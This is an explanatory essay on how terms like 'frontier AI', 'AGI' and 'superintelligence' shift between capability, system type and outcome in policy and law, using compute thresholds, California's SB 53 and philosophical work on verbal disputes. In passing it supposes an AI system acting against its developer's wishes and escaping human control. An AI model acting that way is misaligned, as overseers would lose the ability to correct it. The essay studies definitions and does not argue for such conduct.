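# Capability, system or outcome: how definitions of advanced AI shift their meaning in policy and law

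## What a definition of advanced AI can refer to

"Advanced AI" is a loose term for artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of the day. Governments, companies and researchers also use many narrower terms, such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "superintelligence", "frontier model" and "systemic risk". Several of these have recently moved from research papers into legislation, where a company's legal duties can depend on whether its model fits the definition. The terms refer to several kinds of thing, and the meaning of a single term often varies between documents.

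"Frontier AI" can refer to an ability, a class of models or a danger. Some writers use it for models that can do as much as the best existing ones, or more. California's 2025 law, SB 53, applies it to broadly trained, general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick. A model's test scores don't affect whether it qualifies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for highly capable models that could threaten public safety. A model can easily meet one of these definitions without meeting the other two.

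### Capability, system type and outcome

A term's referent is the thing in the world that it refers to. Terms for advanced AI mostly refer to a capability, a type of system or an outcome, and people have to check for each in a different way.

A capability is something an AI system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it ever does it. A model that could design a pathogen has that capability even if nobody asks it to. Testing for a capability requires specifying the conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a technical paper on transferring abilities between models, defines this formally. The researcher chooses a range of questions q, a range of prompts p for asking them, and a score m for the answers of a model M. The model has the capability if its average score is high enough, E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ, where τ is a baseline it must clearly beat, and if small changes of wording do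 not undermine the result. A question such as "can it do chemistry?" therefore has no definite answer until someone has fixed the questions, prompts, scoring and baseline.

Passing a test is also stronger evidence about a capability than failing one. A model that passes repeatedly has the capability, but one that fails may have it too and only need a different prompt. *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can draw out, from absent ones, which require more training. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds that a single wrong answer may come from an unclear question or a fault in the marking software, so it treats a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test items. For dangerous capabilities, developers sometimes test people as well as models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from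 the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a trial in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model. The difference in their success rates measures what the model contributes.

A system type is a class of AI models or systems defined by how developers build them, how general they are, or how people use them. "Large language model" is a system type, and so is "software that screens job applicants". An official can check whether a system belongs to the class by reading the training records or asking what the product is for. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and which is now defunct, partly used this approach. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces, required broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters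 (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Anyone with access to the company's files could check both requirements without running the model. Generality is harder to classify because it can mean either what the designers intended or a breadth of ability that only tests reveal. SB 53 uses the first meaning, with the phrase "designed for generality of output" in Orrick's summary.

An outcome is an event or change in society to which AI contributes, such as mass deaths or a sharp rise in economic growth. People can wait for an outcome to happen or try to predict it, but they cannot find it by inspecting a model. SB 53 also includes an outcome in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The National Law Review summarises this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property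 damage, in a single incident. The deaths and damage can be counted after an incident, but competent forecasters may disagree about the risk beforehand.

Some definitions that mention outcomes actually refer to capabilities. "Transformative AI" usually means AI whose effects would rival those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, defines it more precisely as software that causes a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth, assuming that people use it wherever doing so would be profitable. Because of that assumption, software that nobody uses could still qualify, so the definition describes a capability and uses an outcome to measure it. Without the assumption, one would check growth statistics to see whether the software qualified.

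Other definitions combine all three referents in one sentence. Anderljung and colleagues write of foundation models (a system type) that could possess dangerous capabilities (a capability) sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety (an outcome). Combining them is acceptable if the reader knows which part decides a disputed case.

It also matters whether a term refers to a model or a system. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around one or more models, including its tools, instructions and safeguards. The same model can refuse a dangerous request in one product and answer it in another, so what "it" can do may depend on whether the model or the product is being assessed. Executive Order 14110 expressly provided that a model met its definition even if the developer released it with safeguards against the dangerous uses. *California SB 53* (2025) addresses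 a related problem, harm from a model working together with other software. It excludes such harm from "catastrophic risk" if the model did not materially contribute to it.

### Proxies and training compute

Drafters often cannot easily measure what a rule is meant to address, so they choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Proxies in AI law include company revenue, the number of users and, most commonly, training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines as the number of computational operations used in training. Writers express training compute as a power of ten because the numbers are so large. 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion operations, and 10^25 is a tenth of that.

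Compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Capabilities generally cannot be measured until the model exists, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* ranks risk as even harder to measure. The drawback, according to the same paper, is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. In this report's terms, a compute threshold defines a system type. Lawmakers chose that type because it tends to go with a capability, and they worry about the capability because of the outcome it could lead to, but either link can fail separately.

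The link between compute and capability has already weakened. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, when the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining (the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text) made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages and from techniques such as distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, so it is less clear which operations to count. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run.

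Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later training stages, is another proxy with similar problems. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, examined the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his figures for two OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it scored lower on a broad index of capability (137 against 149). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. The two rankings differ because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

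### Ambiguity and vagueness

A term can be unclear because it has several meanings (ambiguity) or because its one meaning has no exact boundary (vagueness), as with "tall".

"Frontier AI" is both ambiguous and vague, and *Regulating the AI Frontier*, by Toner and Fist, separates the two problems. The term is ambiguous because it can mean models at or beyond the current cutting edge, or any model above some level of riskiness. Over time these meanings cover different models, because a model can fall far behind the cutting edge and remain just as dangerous. The term is also vague, even in its cutting-edge sense. Toner and Fist distinguish a "thin" frontier of models with literally unprecedented abilities or scale from a "thicker" one that includes some models a little way behind, and the term doesn't specify how thick the frontier should be.

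Vagueness and ambiguity also need different remedies. A numerical threshold can resolve vagueness, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary, but resolving ambiguity requires choosing between meanings. With a threshold of 10^26, a company can tell exactly which models are in the class, but not whether the class exists because its members are new, capable or dangerous. Anyone deciding whether to move the threshold has to answer that question.

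In conversation, people can easily miss that they are using one term for different things. One governance specialist quoted in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* complains that people sometimes discuss transformative AI as a particular system and sometimes as a general state of the world. The difference matters to a regulator, who could inspect a system but would have no developer to contact about a state of the world.

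### Maas's survey of the vocabulary

The fullest catalogue of these terms is the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. It collects 101 definitions of 69 terms. Maas asks what people want a definition for, rather than which one is correct, and finds three purposes: to build AI, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it. A researcher building a system needs a technical goal, whereas a regulator needs a definition that an agency and a company can both understand and use.

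The choice of definition affects what people notice and conclude. Maas cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to favour definitions based on technical function, while policymakers tend to favour ones based on human-like performance, which may draw policymakers' attention towards future threats. He also cites Murdick and colleagues, who showed that the definition of "AI research" affects which country appears to lead in it.

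Maas sorts the terms into four groups. They match the three referents only in part:

| Maas's group | Some of its terms | What the definitions mostly refer to |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the AI | foundation model, AGI, superintelligence | A system type or a capability, depending on the term |
| Development path | seed AI, whole-brain emulation, frontier model (by compute) | A system type |
| Societal change | transformative AI, general-purpose technology | An outcome, with some capabilities mixed in |
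| Critical capabilities ("risk-based") | scientist model, frontier model (by ability or danger), value lock-in | A capability, with some outcomes and system types mixed in |

"Frontier model" appears in two of the groups because people define it by compute, by ability relative to other models, and by dangerous capabilities. AGI also appears twice. Most definitions of AGI describe a form of AI. Maas places a few that concern economically valuable work under societal change, though they largely describe what the systems can do.

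Maas defines the last group by specific critical capabilities that could enable extreme impacts, although its label, "risk-based", suggests the likelihood and severity of harm. The terms in the group also refer to different kinds of things. A "scientist model" is a model with flexible research skills, which is a capability. "Value lock-in", in one definition, is an event that makes a set of values persist for an extremely long time, which is an outcome. The EU's "high-risk AI system" is a system type, defined partly by whether the AI serves as a safety component of a product. So even a taxonomy written to clear up this kind of confusion gives a group a label that doesn't match its definition. The reason is probably that nobody can inspect a model for a future harm, so writers who care about harm define terms by the nearest thing they can test and keep the old name.

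Maas considers this group the most promising basis for regulation but warns that many of its terms need more work. People may be able to apply outcome terms only in retrospect, once the AI has spread through the economy. Compute thresholds can be applied in advance, but Maas calls them a possibly unstable proxy. Lawmakers have mostly accepted that risk so far. California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, as Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

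### What a definition does in a statute

A poor definition that would cause misunderstanding in a research paper gives duties to the wrong people in a statute. A law's definitions determine who must file reports or publish safety plans, and what a regulator can enforce. According to Maas, drafters can use a definition to set the limits of a word's ordinary meaning, extend that meaning, narrow it, or mix these techniques. If the defined class does not match the law's purpose, or stops matching it as technology changes, the result is what he calls governance misspecification.

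When a statute does not define a word, courts in many jurisdictions use its ordinary meaning, which may differ from the one specialists intended. Toner and Fist, for example, regard the moving cutting edge as the more intuitive sense of "frontier". If a legislature wrote "frontier model" with dangerous models in mind but left the term undefined, a court might well apply the law only to the newest models.

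Even when a statute defines a term, people may still dispute what it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes an American case about the phrase "small electric motor", which an energy statute defined too loosely to settle every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule covering motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower, and a manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was too powerful to count as small. The court found the statute ambiguous (a word lawyers also use for vagueness) and accepted the department's reading, as the doctrine of the time required. The Supreme Court has since abandoned that doctrine, so a court today would be freer to choose the reading it found more faithful to the statute. A phrase like "highly capable" in an AI law can lead to the same kind of lawsuit.

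### Three invented systems

Concrete cases are the quickest way to find out what a definition refers to. The three below are invented, though each has real relatives.

Case A is a general model that was trained with 4×10^25 operations and matches professionals at most computer-based work. Its developer has released it with safeguards. Very capable models below the 10^26 line already exist. According to IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

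Case B is a specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations. It cannot hold a conversation, but it could materially help someone cause an epidemic. Toner and Fist argue similarly that an advanced version of a narrow tool such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could pose serious risks, yet is very unlike the large general models that people have in mind when they discuss frontier AI. Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Case B would cross that threshold if it were trained mainly on such data.

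Case C is a general model trained with 2×10^26 operations, five times as many as case A, but its abilities are below those of case A and ordinary for its year. Such models may become common. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030, and they cannot all be among the best of their year.

The three uses of "frontier AI" cover different cases. A definition by compute, with the threshold at 10^26, covers only case C. A definition by general ability relative to the best models covers only case A. A definition based only on severe danger to the public would cover case B. Whether it would also cover case A depends on what dangerous things the model in that case can do, and on whether "model" means the bare network or the product with its safeguards on.

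## How a change of referent breaks an argument

"Frontier AI" can cover case A on one definition and case C on another without causing harm, provided that each speaker keeps to one definition. The problem arises when someone supports a claim about one referent and then applies it to another because the word is the same. Logicians call this mistake equivocation, where a word changes its meaning between the steps of an argument that works only if the meaning stays fixed. In the classroom example, feathers are light, and nothing light can be dark, so feathers cannot be dark. The mistake is easy to spot there because the two senses of "light" are unrelated. It is harder to spot with "AGI" and "superintelligence" because the different senses of each term are much closer together.

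### The claim in four premises

The claim that this mistake affects AI policy rests on four premises:

1. Key terms for advanced AI have more than one referent.
2. Those referents can come apart, so that one is present and another absent.
3. People move from one referent to another without marking the move.
4. Some of their conclusions, comparisons and legal duties depend on the move.

If all four are true, some widely held conclusions about AI have less support than they appear to, and some legal duties fall on the wrong companies.

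Definitions of advanced AI refer to different kinds of things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several definitions of AGI that forecasters use. One concerns the economically valuable tasks a system can perform, and another concerns whether it matches the mental versatility of a well-educated adult. Both refer to capabilities. A third refers to outcomes, namely measurable effects on the whole economy. Definitions of "AI" vary in a similar way. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) points out that some refer to a discipline ("the science of...") and others to a kind of system. A law that used the first kind of definition would, read literally, regulate a field of research.

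The second premise matters because swapping two referents is harmless if they always occur together. Mammals have both hearts and kidneys, so a vet who confused "mammals with hearts" with "mammals with kidneys" would still treat the right animals. But the referents of terms for advanced AI can occur separately. Case A has the ability without the compute, case C has the compute without the ability, and case B is dangerous without being general or large. Any of the three could sit unused on a server and produce no outcome. An outcome can also occur without an advanced capability. For example, case C's ordinary errors could kill many people if a hospital group let it set drug doses unsupervised.

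The same separation has happened in real law. In the 1990s, American export controls treated any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second as "high-performance". Chips improved so quickly that this threshold no longer identified the computers that mattered. Officials had to update it six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries, according to the Institute for Law & AI review by Matthijs Maas.

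Referents also differ because a capability is several steps away from an outcome. Maas describes capabilities as giving rise to applications, which then change behaviour and society. For a dangerous capability, the steps run from the capability to a system, to the system's deployment, and then to the harm. Each step needs a further premise, as case B shows. Suppose the developer in case B offers its model only through a website that blocks requests involving dangerous viruses. The model then has the capability but the system may not, so the first step needs the premise that safeguards are missing or that someone can get round them. The next step needs a premise about access, because fewer people can use a model restricted to twelve vetted laboratories than one that anybody can download. The last step needs a premise about intent, since somebody has to want an epidemic, and another about society's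 defences, since companies that synthesise DNA may refuse the order, or doctors may detect the outbreak early and contain it.

The premise about intent changes with the kind of harm. For an accident, it becomes a premise about error, and for an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes, a premise about the goals that training has given the system. In each case, someone who reasons from "the model can" to "people will die" relies on all of these premises, whether or not they state them.

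The third premise, that people make the move without marking it, is easier to illustrate than to measure. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI exists or is near to people using different definitions "without marking the difference". Maas reports that writers often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) finds the same with "human-like" intelligence, which means thinking by processes like ours, and "human-level" intelligence, which means thinking as well as we do. A chess program can easily be human-level without being human-like. The paper also suggests that rival definitions of AGI may be answers to different questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, however, states that it mainly uses AGI to mean human-level general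 capability, not economic transformation. The third premise is therefore true of many discussions, but it needs checking in each case.

The fourth premise makes the other three important. If one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2060, they may agree about the future but have different milestones in mind, and survey answers do vary with the wording of the question. A change of meaning can also misdirect legal duties. A legislature might hear testimony about models like case B, resolve to regulate "dangerous frontier models", and then define them as models above 10^26 operations. The developer of case C would then have to file safety reports, while the developer of case B would not. This could happen even if every legislator understood the testimony and every clause was clear, because the term's meaning changed from dangerous models to large ones between the hearing and the drafting.

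*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines an argument whose conclusion depends on such a shift. The argument, a simplified version of one common between 2023 and 2025, is that AI systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. "Better than a well-educated adult" could mean better at each of a chosen set of tasks, or at least as good across the adult's whole range of abilities, including long-term memory. The second standard, which psychological testing suggests, is much harder to meet. The evidence in the argument meets the easier standard, but the phrase brings to mind the harder one. Both standards concern capabilities, so a term's meaning can shift even when its referent stays within one category. Aguilera Briones concludes only that nobody can judge the argument until its proponents choose a standard,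 not that it is false. Newer systems may well pass tests that the systems of 2025 failed, but an argument of this form would still have the same gap between its evidence and its conclusion.

### An alarmed argument and a dismissive one

People who fear AI and people who doubt it both make this mistake. The alarmed version goes:

1. Superintelligence means catastrophe.
2. A company is building superintelligence.
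3. So the company is building a catastrophe.

The second step is plausible if "superintelligence" refers to a capability, or to a product that a company hopes to sell. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, increasingly describes the company's goal as superintelligence instead of AGI, and suggests that the choice between the two words has become largely a matter of product planning. The first step is true by definition if "superintelligence" refers to AI that escapes human control and ruins civilisation. But then the second step says that the company is building something that will ruin civilisation, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. If "means" is instead short for "would lead to", "superintelligence" can keep one referent throughout, but the first step is then an enormous, unsupported prediction.

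A repaired version keeps to the capability and states the missing premises:

1. The company is trying to build a system that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work.
2. It will probably succeed.
3. If it does, the system will probably gain access to the means of causing harm on a vast scale.
4. With that access, the system or its users will probably pursue aims that would cause such harm.
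5. Safeguards and society's defences will probably fail to prevent it.
6. So the project carries a serious risk of catastrophe.

This conclusion is weaker because four steps now include a "probably". The chance that all four hold is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps hold. If each is 60 percent, the product is 0.6^4, or about 13 percent. At 90 percent each it is about 66 percent, and at 30 percent it is below 1 percent. These numbers are illustrative and cover only one route to disaster, so other routes would add to the total. People who disagree about the risk could compare their estimates for each step to find the source of their disagreement. The repaired argument for alarm is still worth taking seriously, since most people would consider a 13 percent chance of catastrophe intolerable.

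The dismissive version runs in the other direction:

1. AGI would transform the economy.
2. No such transformation has happened.
3. So AGI does not exist.
4. So AI systems lack the abilities that people call AGI.

The first three steps are valid if "AGI" means AI that has transformed the economy, or would do so as soon as it existed. The fourth step uses "AGI" to mean a capability, which, as Case A shows, can exist before growth statistics change. A model that matches professionals at most computer-based work could have come out last month, and its potential customers might still be negotiating contracts, checking the legal position and deciding which jobs to give it.

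To repair this argument, its proponent has to add premises about use and time:

1. If AI systems could do most computer-based work, and firms had been free to use them profitably for several years, economic growth would have risen sharply.
2. Growth has not risen sharply.
3. So either the systems cannot do that work, or firms have not been free to use them in that way, or they have not had enough time.

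Someone who wants to conclude that the abilities are absent has to rule out the other two explanations. The economic evidence still counts, but how much depends mainly on how long a model with those abilities would have been on sale. Suppose a person thinks a model like case A is as likely to exist as not, and that the probability of ordinary growth is 99 percent without such a model and 90 percent with one that has been on sale for a year. Ordinary growth figures should then lower the person's confidence that the model exists only from 50 to about 48 percent. If the model would have been on sale for fifteen years, and the probability of ordinary growth in that case were only 20 percent, confidence should fall to about 17 percent.

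Some forecasters try to avoid the problem by defining AGI as AI that could feasibly automate more than 90 percent of the job roles that existed in 2025, whether or not anyone adopts it. This definition still refers to a capability. As Aguilera Briones remarks, though, it is hard to establish feasibility without deploying the system, so people will keep turning to economic statistics.

### Banning the disputed word

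These repairs informally apply a method that philosophers have described in detail. In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He borrows his first example from William James. A man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. The dispute ends once someone distinguishes two senses of "going round". The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he doesn't move from its front to its side and then behind it.

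Real disputes are rarely so neat, and people often cannot define the words they are using. Chalmers therefore proposes a test that doesn't require definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary about which the parties still disagree, and which is part of the original dispute. Roughly, this means that if they came to agree on the new sentence, either way, they would agree on the old one too.
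3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute had some substance, and the parties can continue with the new sentence. If there isn't, the dispute was probably only about the word.

An engineer might think that case A is AGI while an economist thinks it isn't. If they stop using the term, they may find that they agree about which tasks the model can do, how many firms use it and how much the economy has grown. In that case they were arguing about a label. Or the economist may think that the model's test results exaggerate how well it would do in a real office. That is a factual disagreement about capability, which an experiment could settle.

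For arguments of the form "what is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the word with numbered versions. Let AGI₁ be a system that can do most computer-based work, and AGI₂ be AI that has transformed the economy. The engineer and the economist may both accept that AGI₁ exists and AGI₂ doesn't, but disagree about whether the first will bring about the second within ten years, which is a better argument than their original one. Chalmers would call the original dispute partly verbal, as he thinks many philosophical disputes are. He also stresses that no sentence is verbal in itself, so "Case A is AGI" might be a question of labels for these two people and a factual question for another pair.

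The test has limits. It can turn up a disagreement that is only about the word, such as whether companies should be allowed to decide what "AGI" means. People can reasonably care about that, but they would learn nothing about the model by resolving it, so Chalmers excludes such cases. The test can also fail when a word expresses a concept so basic that no other words can replace it. If a language had only one moral term, "good", people who couldn't use it would be unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such exceptions are rare in English. "AGI" and "frontier model" are surely not among them, because people can easily describe tasks, training runs and harms without either term.

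Chalmers thinks that some disputes about words matter. Whether a killing counts as murder is partly a question about a word, and someone's liberty depends on it. Contracts and promises are similar, and words like "torture" and "terrorism" carry a judgement that affects how a community responds. A company that owes money when its partner achieves "AGI" cannot drop the argument because it turns out to be verbal, and neither can a court faced with one of the American bills that now use the word "superintelligence". The test can show that the parties agree on all the facts, but somebody still has to decide what the word covers.

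### Contested words and confused ones

Some words seem to invite permanent argument, and the British philosopher W. B. Gallie thought this could be a good thing. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) describes an imaginary sport, similar to skittles, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. There are no points or judges. One team relies on speed, another on accuracy, and each team's supporters call their own side the true champions. They disagree about what counts as good play, and no result could prove any of them wrong. Gallie believed that "art", "democracy", "social justice" and "a Christian life" work in roughly this way.

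Gallie gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. It must express approval of some achievement, and the achievement must be internally complex, so that people can rank its parts differently and describe it in rival ways. It must also be open to change in circumstances that nobody can predict. People who use the word must know that others contest their use and have some grasp of their opponents' criteria. Gallie realised that a muddled word could meet these five conditions if two groups argued endlessly while using it for different things, so he added two more. All the users must accept the authority of a common original, or "exemplar", such as the long tradition of popular revolts and reforms that rival democrats claim to continue. It must also be plausible that their competition helps to preserve or develop what was valuable in the original.

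Aguilera Briones finds that "AGI" meets several of these conditions, because the term expresses approval, is complex and open to revision, and rival groups knowingly use it against each other. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether there is a common exemplar. The human mind is the obvious candidate. If it is accepted as the exemplar, an argument about whether general intelligence depends more on learning quickly, on broad knowledge or on acting independently resembles the argument about speed and accuracy between the supporters in Gallie's example. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) reaches a similar view by arguing that people lack an agreed definition of intelligence because their values conflict, and that which kinds of intelligence are worth building is a political and social question. Because such a disagreement is about values, more test results would not end it.

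A word that switches between an ability and an event does not meet Gallie's last two conditions. If one person uses "AGI" for a system's abilities and another uses it for a jump in economic growth, they are not offering rival accounts of one achievement. The same is true of "frontier model" when one speaker means a large training run and another means a danger to the public. Gallie wanted to distinguish muddled words like these from contested ones, and we can separate their meanings without losing anything of value.

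Even a properly contested concept may be a bad choice for a statute. Gallie conceded that competition over such a concept might do more harm than good, for example if rival supporters formed savage political factions, and he declined to predict whether the contest over "democracy" would. He also wrote that these contests never end in a "definite or judicial knock-out", but a court has to decide whether the company before it owes a duty under the statute.

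### Retreating to a safer meaning

A word's second meaning can be convenient for someone defending a claim. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, compared certain doctrines to a medieval castle with a bailey, a pleasant piece of land protected only by a ditch, and a motte, a cramped stone tower that attackers cannot take. The owner lives in the bailey, retreats to the motte under attack, and returns when the attackers leave. Similarly, a person may hold an exciting claim that is hard to defend and, when challenged, fall back on a dull one that is easy to defend.

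The simplest way to change a term's referent is with what Shackel calls a Troll's Truism, an ambiguous sentence that is false in its exciting sense and trivially true in its other sense. His example is "morality is socially constructed", which sounds radical until the speaker explains that "morality" here only means people's beliefs about right and wrong. "Superintelligence is already here" could work the same way. It suggests to investors that machines have surpassed humanity, but the speaker can tell a sceptical engineer that it means software that beats experts at a few tasks. Shackel adds that once a word has such a double meaning, many other authors can use it. A journalist who never saw the modest definition might repeat the claim in an article about the end of disease or the end of the human race.

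It is easy to accuse people of this unfairly. In a later post on the Practical Ethics blog, Shackel corrected readers who had started to call the motte and bailey a fallacy, or a kind of equivocation. It is a doctrine, meaning a set of claims, rather than a faulty argument, and someone can retreat from a bold claim to a modest one without changing the meaning of any word. Suppose a person predicts that AI will cause mass unemployment and then, under questioning, predicts only that it will change many jobs. They have retreated, but "unemployment" meant the same thing throughout. They commit a fallacy if they offer the evidence for the modest claim as support for the bold one.

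The correction also applies to groups. Suppose one researcher warns of extinction and another in the same field warns only of unreliable software. Neither has committed a fallacy, because neither has made both claims. Shackel thinks critics may still object when people declare allegiance to a common doctrine and some of them advance the bold claims under cover of others who defend the modest ones. But critics have to show that such a doctrine exists, and it isn't enough that the people work in the same field or use the word "AGI".

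### Replacing a word openly

People can also change a word's meaning on purpose and in public. Rudolf Carnap, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, called this explication, which means replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that serves its purpose better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the 2006 definition of "planet" as a largely uncontroversial example. Astronomers had found several objects similar to the known planets and had no binding rule for classifying them. They agreed that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

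Under Carnap's procedure, anyone proposing to replace a concept should first make clear which sense of the old word is at issue, by separating it from other senses and giving examples, counterexamples and synonyms. The replacement should be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful (in science, useful for stating general laws) and, least importantly, simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that similarity keeps the new concept relevant to the original context, while the other three requirements make sure that it is an improvement. Because the old concept was inexact, a replacement can only be more or less satisfactory, not simply correct or incorrect.

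The compute threshold shows what happens when someone skips the first stage. "More than 10^26 operations" is an excellent replacement for "large training run". It is just as exact and simple when it replaces "model that could endanger the public", but there it fails the requirement of similarity. The failure is easy to overlook because the number's exactness makes it look equally authoritative in both roles.

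The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap's method, arguing that giving an everyday word an exact scientific meaning only changes the subject and doesn't solve the problems people had with the everyday concept. The objection has some force for AI. If the public is worried about losing control of powerful machines, a law about training compute may well be about something else. W. V. O. Quine's version of explication offers a way to check. Quine held that a replacement for a troublesome expression succeeds if it serves the same purposes with less trouble. So whoever redefines a term, including anyone drafting a law, should first state what people were using it for. Explication and equivocation both change a word's meaning, but explication does so openly, so others can check whether conclusions about the old meaning still hold.

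### Objections

A loose word can work well as the name of a topic. Governments have run ministries and passed laws under the names "environment" and "energy" for decades, though neither word has agreed boundaries. Legal duties, however, usually depend on narrower terms inside the law. American manufacturers, for example, went to court over "small electric motor", not "energy". Aguilera Briones makes a similar distinction between the purposes of a definition. People who only want a shared vocabulary for working together can tolerate vagueness that would be unworkable for people who need a verdict on a particular system. "Advanced AI" is therefore harmless in the title of a conference or a government office, but it becomes a problem when an argument or a duty depends on whether a particular case counts.

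A more serious objection is that people sometimes leave words ambiguous deliberately because ambiguity is useful. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how this works in business. Broad promises attract many different researchers, investors and citizens, who can each read their own hopes into them. These promises also survive disappointment, because the people who make them can adjust or rename them. A narrowly defined technology lacks this flexibility, so it recovers less easily from failure. Belsunces Gonçalves, a critic of the industry, regards this as a way for companies to gain money and influence, but campaigners can benefit from it too. A trade unionist who fears for jobs, a biologist who fears engineered diseases and an officer who fears losing control of weapons could all sign a petition against "superintelligence". If somebody insisted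 on a definition first, there might be no petition. Chalmers calls what the signatories share "verbal agreement", in which people accept the same sentence because they understand a key word in it differently.

Another argument for leaving terms loose at an early stage is that lawmakers have to choose their categories before anyone fully understands a technology, a difficulty Maas describes and which is known as the Collingridge dilemma. A precise definition may then lock in a mistake, as the export controls on computers did. On this view, a loose term keeps options open until people know more.

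These are good reasons to tolerate ambiguity in a petition or early in a debate, but they are weaker once somebody has to act. If the petition succeeds and a legislature asks which systems to stop, the unionist will point to case A and the biologist to case B, while the officer may care less about the model than about what the army connects it to. Whoever writes the definition will decide which of them gets what they signed for, and that person may be a lobbyist none of them has met. Aguilera Briones likewise argues that whoever controls the working definition of AGI also controls when people can say it has arrived, which affects company valuations and regulation. A coalition can often avoid this danger by agreeing on a measure and keeping its separate reasons. The unionist and the biologist could both support a rule that developers must publish test results before releasing a model, without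 pretending to fear the same thing. A legislature can also leave a term open and instruct an agency to define it. This is legitimate, and it differs from slippage because everyone can see that the question is still open.

The last objection is that most disputes about AI are about facts and values, so perfect definitions would not settle them. This is largely right. Maas warns that arguing over words solves few problems by itself, and Aguilera Briones accepts that research on how AI systems behave and what risks they pose can proceed without the label "AGI". After the ambiguous word is removed from the alarmed argument, people can still disagree about whether safeguards will hold. After the dismissive argument is repaired in the same way, they can still disagree about how quickly firms adopt new tools. In both cases, though, they can see more clearly what evidence would help. Definitions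 cannot be entirely neutral either, because whether a legislature regulates an ability, a model size or a harm depends on what it wants to protect. Two legislators could accept every definition in a bill, agree that it covers case B, and still vote on opposite sides because one of them would accept a small chance of an epidemic for the sake of the medicines the model might help to discover.

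## Artificial general intelligence as several different measures

Most definitions of artificial general intelligence refer to a capability, but they don't all refer to the same one. *Pathways to AGI* compares company definitions that are worded similarly but set different thresholds. Microsoft describes AGI as the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks. Google requires AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI requires autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that equalled people at 80 percent of cognitive tasks would meet Google's definition but not Microsoft's. It might not meet OpenAI's either, because that definition requires a system to outperform people. The companies also don't specify which humans they mean, so the comparison could be with the best person at each task, an average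 person or one picked at random.

Better drafting could remove those differences. The definitions also disagree about what the achievement is, and drafting alone cannot fix that.

### What each definition counts

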